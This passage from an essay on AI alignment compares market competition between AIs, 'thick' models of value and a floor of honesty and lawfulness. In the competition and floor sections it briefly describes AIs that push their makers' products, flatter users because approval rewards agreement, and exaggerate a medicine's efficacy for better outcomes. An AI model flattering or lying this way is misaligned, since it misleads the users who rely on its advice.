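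That needn't be bad for consumers, but it could be bad for anyone who isn't one. Many people dislike causing animals to suffer and still eat meat. If AI systems could suffer, and those that did were more productive, their owners might make a similar choice.

One reply is that people with a thousand times today's income may have nothing left to buy for themselves and may turn to larger causes. However, people today are far richer than their ancestors, and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of what they have.

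A better reply is that people don't always shop the way they vote, as California's ban on eggs from caged hens showed. An AI trained on Californians' shopping would keep ordering the cheap eggs, while one trained on their votes would support the ban. The argument about selfish wants therefore applies mainly to AI that people buy for themselves, and less to AI that acts under laws they choose together.

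### Competition between AIs

Markets may also help to align AI. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues ask whether a user can do well when every available AI serves its maker's interests instead of hers. They prove that she can, provided that some weighted mix of the makers' aims matches her own. If *u* is what the user wants and *U₁* to *Uₖ* are the makers' aims, there must be weights *w* that are not negative, and a constant *c*, for which

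*w₁U₁* + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* ≈ *u*

In their example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. There are two drugs, X and Y, and each is right for half the patients. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each company cares about patients as much as the doctor does, but it also gains 5 whenever its own drug is sold and loses 5 whenever its rival's is. The table shows average results per patient.

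| The doctor uses | Doctor | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that always recommends X | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| An honest AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| An AI that always recommends Y | 8 | 3 | 13 |

Neither company wants what the doctor wants, but their two columns average to exactly the doctor's column, because each sale one company gains is a sale the other loses. If the doctor is using the AI that always recommends X, company Y can raise its result from 3 to 10 by offering an honest AI, and the doctor will switch. Company X then can't win the doctor back with a biased AI.

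The general proof works the same way. Suppose the market has settled and the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Any company could offer that AI, and she would choose it. None does, so every company must find the present outcome at least as good as the one with the aligned AI. The present outcome must then also score at least as well on any weighted mix of the companies' aims. But one such mix matches the user's own aim, on which the aligned AI scores higher, so the market can't have settled there. If the mix matches her aim only to within an error of *ε*, she can end up at most 2*ε* worse off than with the aligned AI.

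The result depends on the companies' biases cancelling out, which won't happen if every company leans the same way. Suppose exercise would be worth 12 to every patient, and the same investors own both companies, so that each company gains 5 from any drug sale. An AI that recommends the right drug now gives each company 10 + 5 = 15, while one that recommends exercise gives it 12, so neither will offer an AI that recommends exercise. Chatbot makers would be in the same position if they all profited from keeping people online longer.

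To test the assumption, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as a stand-in for a human user, then had 100 "AIs" with differently worded instructions rate them too. The best weighted mix of the AIs' ratings had an error about 52 per cent smaller than the best single AI's. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75 per cent. They also compared nine language models with people who had answered American opinion surveys, and the best mix again came closer to a person's views than any single model.

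These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the assumption holds in a real market. The AIs were language models with different instructions, not products whose makers had money at stake. A mix can also match the user's aims much better than the best single AI does and still not match them closely. The theorem limits the largest gap between the mix and the user's aims, while these tests measured the average squared gap, which can be small even if the mix is badly wrong about a few important decisions.

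Collina and colleagues also simulated competition in small games with up to six AIs. The user never did worse than the theorem allows, and in most cases adding a second AI helped her significantly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the theory unrealistically assumes users can work out which AI serves them best and how much to believe it.

The original theory covers only one user, or many who want the same thing. A follow-up from the same group, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to users who disagree. If companies can offer each user a different model, then under a similar assumption, each user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the companies know. But if each company must offer everyone the same model, competition can fail completely, and in one example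 no company's AI reveals anything useful. A company may hold back information that would help one user because another would act on it in a way the company dislikes.

A single model can still work under a stronger assumption, roughly that each company's aims are a mix of its users' aims. This assumption fit the survey data less well, with errors about 40 per cent larger than under the weaker one, and some demographic groups were harder to match than others. So competition between AIs, like markets in general, works best when people who disagree can each have their own version.

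Even then, "aligned" means only that each user gets what she wants, so if the landlord wants intimidating letters, competition will help him find the AI that writes them best.

### Modelling values instead of preferences

Some researchers trace the problem to collecting preferences at all, because preferences leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* recommends "thick models of value", which would represent those reasons and distinguish lasting values from impulses, addictions and slogans.

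In one existing method, people describe what they would pay attention to when making a hard choice. In one case, they considered how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might start with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after an interview with a language model, say that it matters that she can talk to mentors with more life experience. Other participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method favours the values judged wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent said that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

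This can uncover agreement that a choice between two answers would hide. But asking people which value is wiser is still a way of combining their judgements, and people who disagree about abortion may disagree about wisdom too. A value such as talking to mentors also doesn't specify what the mentors should say.

*Full-Stack Alignment* would extend the idea to markets. An AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay a company according to how much it improved their lives, so that a gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy instead of when they kept paying. But it is hard to measure how well someone's life is going, and a company paid according to such a measure has a reason to manipulate it, as social media companies do with engagement. The paper describes thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical".

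*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes building many AIs, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than giving one powerful AI the combined preferences of humanity. For example, users and non-users could accept the same rules for a good assistant without sharing any other aims. This resembles Hayek's case for common rules, and it raises the questions Buchanan faced about who gets to agree and what happens if they can't.

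### A floor that preferences can't override

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as a target for AI training. They argue that preferences can be harmful even when they are widely shared. People say they want honest advice, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training on their approval produces flattery. Representing everyone's values would also mean representing the roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide who believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

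One proposal is that an AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Honesty is a limit that isn't weighed against good results, because some lies have good results. For example, a patient may take her medicine more reliably if an AI exaggerates how well it works, so an AI trained only on outcomes would learn to exaggerate.

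Kazeev and Phan allow many differences above this floor. An AI should adapt to local customs, and it can advise people differently depending on whether they put family or independence first. But it should not help someone pay a bribe just because bribes are normal where they live.

One objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be tested without relying on anyone's preferences, because claims can be checked against facts and the competence of advice can be judged by its results. This is a good answer for accuracy but less convincing for competence, because people first have to agree on which results matter. Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user or treat it as a legitimate disagreement.

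The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Parents may lawfully use physical punishment at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. There, an AI could accurately describe the harm to a parent and still help them go ahead, without lying or breaking the law. Laws against same-sex relationships are a harder case, because Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law by how predictably and evenly a government applies its rules, and a government could apply an unjust rule evenly. They accept that values such as gender roles have no outside test and that combining people's views is the only way to settle them. On those values, a developer would still have to choose between rules such as the Borda count, a majority vote and a floor on harm.
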